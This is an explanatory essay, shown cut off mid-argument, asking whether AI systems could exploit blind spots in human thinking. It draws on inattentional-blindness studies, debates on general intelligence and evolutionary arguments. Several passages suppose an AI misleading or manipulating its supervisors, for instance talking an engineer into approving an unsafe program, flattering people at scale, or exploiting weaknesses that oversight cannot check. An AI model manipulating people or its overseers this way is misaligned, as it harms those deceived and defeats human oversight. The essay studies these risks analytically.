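# Could AI Systems Exploit Blind Spots in Human Thinking?

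## What the question asks

A cognitive blind spot is a kind of input or problem that people reliably misjudge without noticing. Psychologists have described many of them. They interest people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because a system that found one could use it to mislead people or steer their choices, and those people might include its supervisors. Nobody knows how many blind spots remain undiscovered, or whether an AI system would find them before people do.

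One version of the question comes from a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. A pseudonymous user, cubefox, had posted a short essay asking whether intelligence and generality are orthogonal, meaning that a system could have any amount of one with any amount of the other. A commenter replied with two questions. The first was whether some task that looks narrow is in fact fully general, so that any system able to do it must also reach some minimal level at every other task that requires intelligence. The second was whether a system could be far more general than humans, just as machines already far surpass people at certain narrow tasks, and whether people have huge blind spots that even an otherwise sub-human AI could exploit in the real world. cubefox's first guess was "probably not", because natural selection should have removed any weakness that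 was easy to fix.

The commenter asks about an AI that is otherwise sub-human, which makes the question harder than it looks. A system that beat people at everything could, unsurprisingly, fool them too. It would be stranger if a system worse than people at most things could still manipulate them because it had found a weakness that is easy to exploit.

Discussing that case requires distinguishing intelligence from generality. Intelligence, in cubefox's sense, is how well a system does the tasks it can do, while generality is the range of different tasks and environments it can learn to handle. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading players of the board game Go, is strong but narrow, because it plays Go extremely well and does nothing else. An insect is poor at any problem a person would call intellectual, but it can find food, shelter and a mate in changing surroundings,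 which AlphaGo cannot do. Writers disagree about how general humans are. While cubefox puts humans and chimpanzees close together, the LessWrong reference entry *General intelligence* puts them far apart.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction more precisely in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Every agent has limited resources, so it starts to fail once tasks get hard enough. They treat generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty, and capability as a separate quantity. On that account, a human blind spot is a gap in human generality, a task that people fail even though they can do others at least as hard.

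An exploit is an input that a person or system chooses because it triggers a blind spot in someone's thinking and moves them toward the chooser's goal. A visual illusion in a textbook is not an exploit, because it triggers a blind spot without serving such a goal. A sound argument that changes someone's mind is not one either, because it works through their judgement and would still persuade them if they knew exactly how it worked.

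### Inattentional blindness

The best-known blind spot is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser and colleagues showed people a film of two overlaid ball games and had them press a key whenever one team passed the ball. Partway through, a woman with an open umbrella walked across the screen. Only six of 28 viewers reported her. Viewers who watched the film without tracking passes always saw her.

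Many psychologists suspected that the ghostly look of the overlaid film explained the result. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, tested that suspicion. They filmed two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. About 45 seconds into each 75-second tape, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a full gorilla suit walked through the players, taking five seconds to cross. Some tapes overlaid separate films, as Neisser's had, while others showed all seven actors filmed together by one camera. Each viewer watched one tape and silently counted one team's passes. Half had the harder task of counting bounced and thrown passes separately. The experimenters then asked a series of questions, from whether the viewer had noticed anything unusual to whether a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) had walked across the screen.

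Of the 192 viewers whose answers counted, 46% missed the intruder. More viewers missed her in the overlaid film, but a third of those who watched the ordinary film did too. The share who noticed her was 64% with the easier counting task and 45% with the harder one. In one further test, six of twelve viewers saw the gorilla when it stopped among the players, faced the camera, thumped its chest and walked off, staying in view for nine seconds.

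The gorilla was black, and 58% of viewers who counted the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those who counted the white team's. This result is the most relevant to exploits because it shows that whoever assigns the counting task has considerable influence over who misses the gorilla. The experiment was not an exploit, since the experimenters wanted only an answer from their viewers, but a pickpocket whose accomplice distracts the victim uses a similar method.

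Experts can also miss things in plain view. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had added an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last set. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training who took the same test. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

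Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) review this and similar work in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* and are fairly critical of it. They point out that Drew's team did not specify what counted as noticing, and that the study cannot show whether expertise helps because only four of 49 people saw the gorilla. By their criteria, a failure is inattentional blindness only if the object is wholly unexpected, the main task can be done without spotting it, and the researchers measure noticing directly. Many medical studies do not meet all three criteria.

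In another study in the review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and 33 of them failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan. One could reasonably say that radiologists are right to ignore a gorilla in a lung, since it isn't a medical finding, but watching for incidental findings such as a breast mass is part of their work. For that reason, missing the mass may not be inattentional blindness in the strict sense. It is still a blind spot, and Hults and colleagues say the mechanism makes no difference to the patient.

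The weakness seems to depend little on ability. A meta-analysis of 38 articles, summarised in the review, found little evidence that people with better working memory or higher fluid intelligence notice more. Relevant experience may help in some settings: in a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. Warning people helps them notice only what the warning names. In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the gorilla film for viewers who knew the trick. He reports in *But Did You See the Gorilla* that they watched for the gorilla, which did appear, but missed other unexpected events in the same film.

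People generally feel that they take in everything in front of them, and so did those who missed the gorilla. Simons and Chabris report that none of the 88 viewers who missed the intruder remembered her when asked directly. Several refused to believe she had been there until they saw the tape again.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) complicates this picture. It reports five experiments on some 25,000 people, all of whom had to give more than a yes or no answer. In one experiment, a red line flashed at the side of the screen while people judged the arms of a cross. Afterwards, 1,634 people said they had noticed nothing unusual, but only 204 of them, about one in eight, were highly confident in that answer. In an earlier run of the same task, 64% of the people who said they had noticed nothing correctly said which side the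 line had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The team also included trials with no extra object, which let them separate what people saw from how ready they were to report it. If H is the share of people who say yes when an object is present, and F the share who say yes when there is none, the usual measure of that readiness is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Zero means no leaning either way, and a positive value means a leaning toward "no". In the largest experiment, where a coloured shape drifted across the screen for five seconds, H was 0.71 and F was 0.073, so c came to 0.45. People were playing safe.

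So "blind" is too strong a word for some of those who miss the object, and most of them are not "certain they had seen everything". But in the drifting-shape experiment, the people who had noticed nothing did only slightly better than chance on the object's colour and shape, and no better than chance on which side it had been. A person with so little information will carry on as if nothing had happened, which is enough for an exploit to work.

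### Failing to find and failing to check

The replay convinced the viewers that they had missed the gorilla. This was a failure to find, in which people miss a solution or an object but can recognise it once someone shows it to them. Such failures are common in everyday life. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of car keys on a cluttered desk, lying exactly where their owner has been looking. Once someone points to the keys, the owner can see that they were there.

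In one study that Hults and colleagues describe, neuroradiologists read brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. On a routine reading, they missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients, so the information was in the scans and the profession had the skill to see it.

A failure to check is worse, because people cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one even when they see both. For example, a driver who knows nothing about engines might hear from one garage that the gearbox is finished and from another that a £10 sensor has failed, with a fluent explanation from each. Pointing out the correct answer does not help, because the driver has already seen all the evidence and lacks the knowledge to weigh it. If the first garage replaces the gearbox and quietly swaps the sensor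 as well, the car will run and the driver will never find out that only the sensor was faulty.

Either failure becomes a blind spot only when the person is unaware of it. Someone hunting for keys knows the keys are missing, and a sensible driver knows he doesn't understand engines and gets a third opinion, so neither has a blind spot. The viewer who thinks the film showed only a ball game does have one, as does the driver who picks the gearbox because that mechanic seemed to know the trade.

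The two failures call for different defences. One honest party who can show people what they missed is enough to defend against a failure to find, because people can still judge what they are shown. That party could well be a machine. A second machine is of limited use against a failure to check, because people would then have to decide which machine to believe. A system would have to hide the truth to exploit a failure to find, but it could exploit a failure to check even if it showed people the true answer next to the false one.

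### Three questions in one

The LessWrong commenter combined three questions that could have different answers: whether human thinking has such blind spots, whether a machine can find them, and whether finding them takes more generality than people have.

Inattentional blindness answers the first question, at least for weaknesses that are already known. It also bears on the third, in a way the commenter may not have expected. Humans found this blind spot with a video camera, a borrowed gorilla suit and a couple of hundred volunteers, by trying things on people and counting what happened. If blind spots are found this way, a narrow system that only varies its inputs and records the responses might find more of them, without understanding people or being general in any interesting sense. Such a system would fit the original question's description of an otherwise sub-human AI rather well.

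People discovered every known blind spot, so we cannot tell from these whether there are others that people are unable to discover, or how many. If some weaknesses rest on facts that no human would think to look for, finding them might require an investigator that considers a wider range of possibilities than humans do.

An AI system could also exploit weaknesses in people that are already known. For example, it could send well-judged flattery to a million people at once, which no human flatterer could do. The victims would be just as deceived, but they would understand what had been done to them if someone showed them the messages. If a system influenced people with an input whose effect nobody could explain, even afterwards, that would be evidence of a new weakness. Success at persuasion alone is not enough to show which kind of weakness a system has exploited.

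## What it would mean to be more general than people

Whether a machine could consider a wider range of possibilities than people do depends on how general people are. Two of the best-known AI researchers disagreed publicly about this in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory.

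Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X by accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation that follows rules. In response to the chess example, he said that although Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

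LeCun and three colleagues answered at greater length in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people very good at the tasks their survival depended on, such as walking and seeing, and left them poor at most others. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but their main reply is that such equivalence would make no difference, because a person with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that people "feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

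Chess does not support that last claim very well, because people can see that they have lost. It does support the weaker claim that people sometimes need a machine to measure a gap in their own ability. Until strong chess programs existed, nobody could measure how far the best human players fell short of good play.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. They differ mainly over whether to judge a mind by what it could learn with unlimited time and memory, or by what it can do with the time and memory it has. The second test fits persuasion, since someone on the phone to a fraudster has a few minutes and other things to think about. Oversight falls between the two, because a company checking an AI system's work can spend months on it, use computers and call in specialists. That brings it closer to the mind Hassabis describes, though still a long way off.

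### Counting the problems

Simple arithmetic can test the claim about a tiny sliver. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on n facts, each either true or false. The facts can combine in 2^n ways. A rule for answering the question must give a yes or a no for every combination, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. Two facts allow 16 rules, four allow 65,536, and five allow about 4.3 billion.

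To be able to store any rule about a set of yes-or-no facts, a mind needs one bit of memory for each combination of those facts. A memory of a million billion bits is large enough for any rule about 49 facts, but not for every rule about 50. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that human abilities cover only a sliver of what is possible. But computers face the same limit, and one with a million times as much memory could store any rule about 69 facts, only 20 more. By this standard, people and computers both fall far short of full generality, and the difference between them is too small to notice.

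Almost all of these rules are also useless. A rule that follows a pattern has a description shorter than its full table of answers, and there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. In any language, fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table. The rest are practically lists of coin tosses. A rival can't exploit someone's failure to predict such a list unless the rival already has it.

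*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post, argued that people are very far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict this.

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a better example than chess, from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's fibres and fitted a device that shuffled their order, always in the same way. The signal would carry the same information as before, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the scene. Nobody has tried this. If he is right, the shuffled signal has plenty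 of structure that the human brain cannot use, but that a program could use if it made no assumption about the order of the fibres.

### Weighting problems by simplicity

If most problems are worthless, a measure of generality should not count them all equally. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one that does not in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

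Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
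- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complex polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

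The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the total. An agent that did very well in those and failed in the infinitely many others would still score close to the maximum. So although people fail at almost every possible problem, their universal intelligence could be either high or low.

The measure captures what seems wrong with narrow systems. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess, scores very low because it can do nothing outside one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. They describe a world with two buttons, where the agent gets a reward whenever it switches buttons. Deep Blue would never work that out, though a person would in a few presses.

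It is less clear how high people would score. Legg and Hutter expect them to do well in extremely simple environments. But they also note that much of the brain is specialised for processing the senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as high. Nobody can calculate the answer, because there is no general method for computing K.

The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights depend on the programming language too, because changing it can add or remove a fixed number of bits from a program's length. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small, but 20 bits would change a weight by a factor of about a million. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report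 that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, concedes that the choice of language may matter in practice. The report uses the score loosely, to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum with no natural stopping point at the human level.

A worse problem for blind spots is that universal intelligence is an average over many environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. Any sensible player is saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. The formula gives games like this little weight, because the exception lengthens the program that describes them. But someone who wants to exploit a player will look for such games. An agent could have very high universal intelligence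 and still be easy to exploit if its opponent chooses the environment.

### What "no free lunch" proves

Goldfeder and colleagues have a second mathematical argument, the no-free-lunch theorem, which people often cite as proof that general intelligence is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short version. A learner sees the right answers to some cases and has to guess the others. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, the share of unseen cases that any learner should expect to get wrong is

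(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of possible answers. For yes-or-no questions that is one half, the same as tossing a coin. The proof takes a line. If all rules are equally likely, then each answer to an unseen case is equally likely too, whatever the learner has seen so far. In such a world, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow.

Real-world problems are plainly not all equally likely, and the theorem does not depend on anyone thinking they are. David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they do not recommend making that assumption. They show that how well a method works depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must lose to it by the same total amount on the rest.

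Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is true only if the system spreads its energy evenly and the tasks have nothing in common, but real tasks have a great deal in common. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible, unlike nearly all the data the theorem averages over, and that neural networks prefer simple patterns. Even the preferences of networks designed for images were useful on tables of quite different data.

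Some arguments on the other side are also bad. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI system could escape the theorem by holding many algorithms and choosing between them, but a procedure for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm. Wolpert uses this case to show how broadly the theorem applies. Scientists normally choose the method that has done best on data it was not trained on, but choosing the method that did worst works just as well when averaged over all possible problems.

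Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simpler rules are more likely, some method beats chance, though they call their result "extremely weak". Wolpert replies that work of this kind assumes what it needs. He is right that logic alone does not require the world to be simple. But a general learner is possible in this world if the world is in fact simple, and evidence from real datasets suggests that much of it is.

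Any learner with a fixed way of guessing, human or machine, is mathematically guaranteed to have problems on which it fails completely. If the truth in every unseen case is the opposite of what the learner would guess, the learner will be wrong every time. It doesn't follow that such problems ever come up in ordinary life, or that anyone could predict a person's guesses well enough to construct one.

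### A human-sized definition

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests for AI, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, rather than over every possible problem. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. He argues that tests of general AI should use human intelligence as their benchmark, and he accepts that what he calls generality is limited. He uses "universality" for a broader ability, which would extend to any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

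Researchers can test this definition, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that in practice it may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The definition also makes clear that a system could exceed people either by learning the same things from less experience or by learning things that people cannot.

Chollet gives examples of tasks that lie outside the human range, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head or thinking in four dimensions. People know they are bad at these. Another of his examples is closer to a blind spot. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. The two tasks look so similar that the difference is surprising. People fail to find the longer route but could recognize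 it if shown, since anyone with a ruler can confirm that one route is longer than another.

### More variables, more speed, better ways to learn

One way to exceed people is to consider more things at once. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford et al., 2005) describes a study in which 30 academics interpreted graphs of made-up data showing how variables interacted. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly if the cake is chocolate, and that difference might depend on whether the cake has icing. Such problems are hard to break into parts because the effect of each variable depends on all the others. The academics were significantly slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and they did no better than chance with five.

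Experts get round this limit by treating several things as one. An economist thinks about "inflation" rather than thousands of prices. That works as long as the parts do not each interact separately with everything else. Where they do, a machine that can handle ten variables together could find patterns that no person would see unaided. For example, it might discover that an advert works only on tired people who live alone, have recently moved house and are reading on a phone late at night. A marketing department would be unlikely to think of that combination of five variables. But once the machine had found it, the department could check it by showing the advert to people who fit the description and people who don't, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

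The academics also became less confident as the problems got harder, so they knew they were losing track. In the sense used here, they had a limit but not a blind spot. Outside a laboratory, however, nobody tells people how many variables a problem has, and someone who considers three out of five may feel fully informed.

Speed is a simpler advantage. A mind that worked like a human one but a thousand times faster could fit a thousand hours of preparation into an hour's conversation. Genewein and colleagues list processing speed, working memory and the rate of taking in information among the advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve. Today's language models can read several books in seconds. A slower mind could eventually reach any idea the faster one had, so people could check its work given enough time, which they would not have in a live conversation.

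The benefits of speed are limited, however. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time, and that experiments on things like societies cannot be sped up without an accurate simulation. A system searching for weaknesses in human judgement could think of a million messages in an afternoon, but people would still take just as long to read and react to them.

The biggest past gains in generality came from new ways of learning. Natural selection takes many generations to build a new skill into a species. Brains allowed an animal to learn within its own lifetime, although most of what it learned died with it. Culture then let people pass on what they had learned through speech, writing and schools, which is how a species that evolved on land came to dive deeper than whales and fly faster than falcons. That comparison appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion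 website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* says that a mind's generality should be judged by how much it learns, not how much it knows, though it acknowledges that no mature theory of generality exists.

The next step may be copying, since programmers can duplicate a digital system complete with everything it has learned, and the copies can pool their experience directly. People have to put their knowledge into words, which listeners may misunderstand. For that reason Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that culture among superintelligent systems would eventually develop much faster than ours, though they note that watching someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them. A human salesperson may learn from a few thousand customers in a career, whereas each of a million copies of an AI salesperson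 could learn from the customers of all the others, and each customer would see only one conversation.

None of these advantages requires an idea that people could not grasp. A large enough difference in degree may feel like a difference in kind to the person at a disadvantage, but it allows different defences, such as asking for more time, writing things down, using software or comparing notes with other customers.

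### Thoughts nobody can think

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some ideas are permanently out of human reach. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that property. A monkey may be able to understand things that a rat cannot, and a person things that a monkey cannot. McGinn saw no reason for the sequence to stop with us, and he thought that people are closed to whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. Yampolskiy quotes a similar remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who pointed out that dogs smell odours that people cannot, and suggested that there could be "unthinkable thoughts" as well.

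The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could understand. His argument draws on computing, where even quite simple computers can run any program that a complicated one can, given enough time and memory. Once a computer reaches that threshold, no other computer can be more general. Deutsch thinks that the ability to create explanations has a threshold too, and that people have crossed it. Other minds might be faster or have better memories, but he thinks people could make up the difference with technology.

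Deutsch's claim is stronger than Hassabis's, and the comparison with computers does not quite establish it, because running a program is not the same as understanding it. A clerk with enough time and paper could work through a chess engine's calculations by hand and play its moves without learning why they were good. Deutsch could answer that the clerk could also study the calculations and look for an explanation. That may be true, but it assumes that there is an explanation small enough for people to use.

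Nobody can give an example of a thought that humans cannot think, so McGinn's side rests its case for cognitive closure on an analogy with other animals. The analogy may fail because those animals, unlike humans, do not write books, build instruments or argue about their own limits.

Whether Deutsch or McGinn is right hardly matters for exploits. Even on Deutsch's view, if people would need three hundred years to understand an idea, no one who encounters it today could understand it. The dispute matters more for oversight, because asking a more capable system to explain itself would always be worthwhile if Deutsch is right, but sometimes pointless if McGinn is.

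### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky describes a weaker condition that does not require a permanent barrier. He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if its best strategies rely on facts people do not know, so that people would not expect the strategies to work even after hearing exactly what they were. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might think of bringing in cold water from a river. But even with a sketch of an air conditioner, they could not see why it would cool a room without first learning how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature and how electricity can drive a motor.

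The air conditioner example goes beyond ordinary surprise because the inventor is using rules that the other person has never heard of. A much stronger chess player's exact moves are also unpredictable, since anyone who could predict them would be just as strong. But both chess players know the rules, and the loser can usually see afterwards what went wrong.

One argument for expecting this from advanced AI comes from history. People in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth but could not have foreseen their methods, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the rules that matter. A second argument is that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and discoveries about it have often been surprising. The gorilla film is one example. Researchers have also used neuroscience to design optical illusions, some of which nobody would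 have found by doodling.

Some subjects are understood well enough to rule out surprises. Chemists can be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky also mentions that the apparent absence of aliens is weak evidence against some kinds of unknown physics, such as faster-than-light travel. These are good reasons for confidence about physics, chemistry and small games, but they offer little reassurance about persuasion.

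People have always tried to influence each other, and they have probably found most of the tricks that are easy to perform with a voice and a face. That offers some reassurance, but they have had much less practice with images adjusted one pixel at a time, or with conversations tailored to one listener using thousands of data points.

The air conditioner example is less alarming than it first seems, because the eleventh-century householder who could not have judged the sketch could still have felt the cold air from the finished machine. People can check many results of superior knowledge even when they could not have produced them. For example, they can use software to verify the proofs that AI systems have recently found for open problems in mathematics. Persuasion is different because people would have to check the result with their own judgement, which the exploit has already changed.

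### Strange intelligence

According to Arbital, a system doesn't have to be well above the human level to be dangerous in this way. It could be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable to them, if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle. The original LessWrong question was about this kind of "otherwise sub-human" AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more fully against a single scale with insects near the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They see no neutral way to weigh success across the great many possible goals and environments. The same objection would also apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which chooses a set of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" because it has the strengths and weaknesses we are used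 to. They expect AI to be "strange", far exceeding people in some respects, falling short of them in others, and sometimes combining brilliance with silly mistakes in the same subject.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is a weakness of image-recognition programs, which will identify a photograph as something else entirely after researchers make changes too slight for people to notice. They point to later work which found that the programs were responding consistently to features that are in the images but that people cannot see. Critics have taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

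If a system can make absurd mistakes and still be highly capable, then its mistakes are not evidence that it could not find a weakness in people. Likewise, finding one weakness would not show that the system was generally superior to people, or that it could find other weaknesses.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. A balanced mind with 10 for each has a power of 1,000. One with scores of 20, 20 and 5 has 2,000, and a lopsided one with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If all three minds took the same effort to build, the lopsided one would give the most power for that effort. Nobody knows whether the effort would be equal, but the example shows that a lopsided mind can be more powerful than a balanced one even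 when each low score reduces its total power. If the score of 100 were for social ability, the lopsided mind would be very good at manipulating people and bad at nearly everything else.

Knowing whether a system is more general than people overall therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether to worry about it. Extra generality matters for persuasion and oversight only where people can neither anticipate what the system produces nor recognise in time that it is wrong or harmful. A bank may be unable to tell a cloned voice from a real one, but if it knows that cloned voices exist, it can call the customer back. Mathematicians can verify an AI system's proof even if they had no idea how it would approach the problem.

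## Would natural selection have removed such weaknesses?

cubefox doubted that people have huge blind spots because evolution should already have found and fixed them. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to survive in varied and changing surroundings, so natural selection has favoured those that could cope with many kinds of problem.
2. Animals also compete. If a species had a serious weakness, some predator, parasite or rival would come to exploit it.
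3. Any individual born with a fix for the weakness would then leave more offspring, and the fix would spread.
4. So any weakness that is both serious and easy to fix should be gone by now.

This argument has some merit. No nonsense word makes strangers hand over their wallets. If one had worked on half of humanity, somebody would have discovered it thousands of years ago, and the people immune to it would have used it to take everyone else's belongings.

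But the second premise holds only if someone can find the weakness. For most of human history, the cleverest rivals people faced were other people, who had the same kind of brain. If nobody can see a weakness, nobody can exploit it, so it creates no disadvantage for selection to act on. The argument therefore applies less well to the weaknesses the LessWrong commenter was asking about, which other people can't see.

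cubefox had two doubts as well. One was that a fix might be out of reach for a brain made of neurons. Brains do a great many things at once, but they are slow at tasks where each step has to wait for the one before. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer processor takes billions of steps. Someone following a long chain of reasoning in their head soon loses track, and no small mutation would change that. The other doubt was that greater generality might become possible only above some level of intelligence that no animal has reached. The precedent cubefox gave was culture, a way of learning that opened up only to a species as clever as ours.

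### Why a flaw might last

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a more systematic test, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. For any drug, implant or genetic change meant to improve healthy people, they ask why people have not already evolved the supposed improvement. The test applies equally well to supposed blind spots. Anyone who claims that people have a serious flaw should be able to explain why selection left it there, and Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of explanation.

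First, the trade-offs have changed. Selection fitted people to life in small bands of hunter-gatherers, and some of its compromises no longer suit them. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of addictive drugs. Heroin and crack cocaine are new, and our ancestors hardly needed the ability to resist a substance that hijacks the brain's reward system. Attention may be a similar case. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that watching the surroundings for predators and enemies was once much more important than concentrating on a page of text for hours. A reader who looks up at every flash in the corner of a screen has a brain suited to the older task, and whoever designs the flashes can exploit that.

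Another explanation is that selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it makes people happy, rich or right. For example, people quickly get used to good fortune and want more, which may have helped our ancestors to reproduce but does little for anyone's contentment. The difference between what selection favours and what people value is especially large in the oversight of AI. An engineer whom a system talks into approving an unsafe program will have as many children as one who refuses. Similarly, a fraud that empties a seventy-year-old's savings account is a disaster for the victim but has almost no effect on how many descendants the victim leaves. Selection would not remove flaws like these even if it had unlimited time.

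The third explanation is that selection could not have made the improvement, or has not had time to. Some things cannot be built from proteins in water, such as the silicon chips Bostrom and Sandberg mention, which would also fit cubefox's point about neurons. Other improvements are possible only in one large jump. People would probably have been healthier without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection cannot remove it gradually.

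The human eye has a literal blind spot that natural selection has not removed. In people and other vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a patch that has no light receptors. The octopus has no such gap because its fibres run behind the retina. Changing our design to that one would mean rebuilding the eye, and the intermediate versions would presumably see worse. People don't notice the gap because the brain fills it in with whatever surrounds it. The blind spot has lasted for about 500 million years, despite all the predators that might have exploited it. However, it does little harm because each eye covers the other's gap, so it is a poor example of a *serious* flaw that selection missed.

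The main limit on natural selection is often time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation giving a 0.1% advantage in reproduction needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Even an enormous advantage of 10% takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. The telephone has existed for about 150 years, or six generations. If one person in 10,000 had been born in 1876 with a gene that protected them against telephone fraud and gave them a 10% advantage, fewer than two in 10,000 would have it today.

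### Rare enemies

Some flaws would survive even with far more time. Suppose a flaw reduces its victim's expected offspring by 1% when a rival exploits it, which happens in one lifetime in 1,000. On average, the flaw reduces a person's expected offspring by a fraction of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. That figure is the selection coefficient, the strength of selection in favour of a gene that fixes the flaw.

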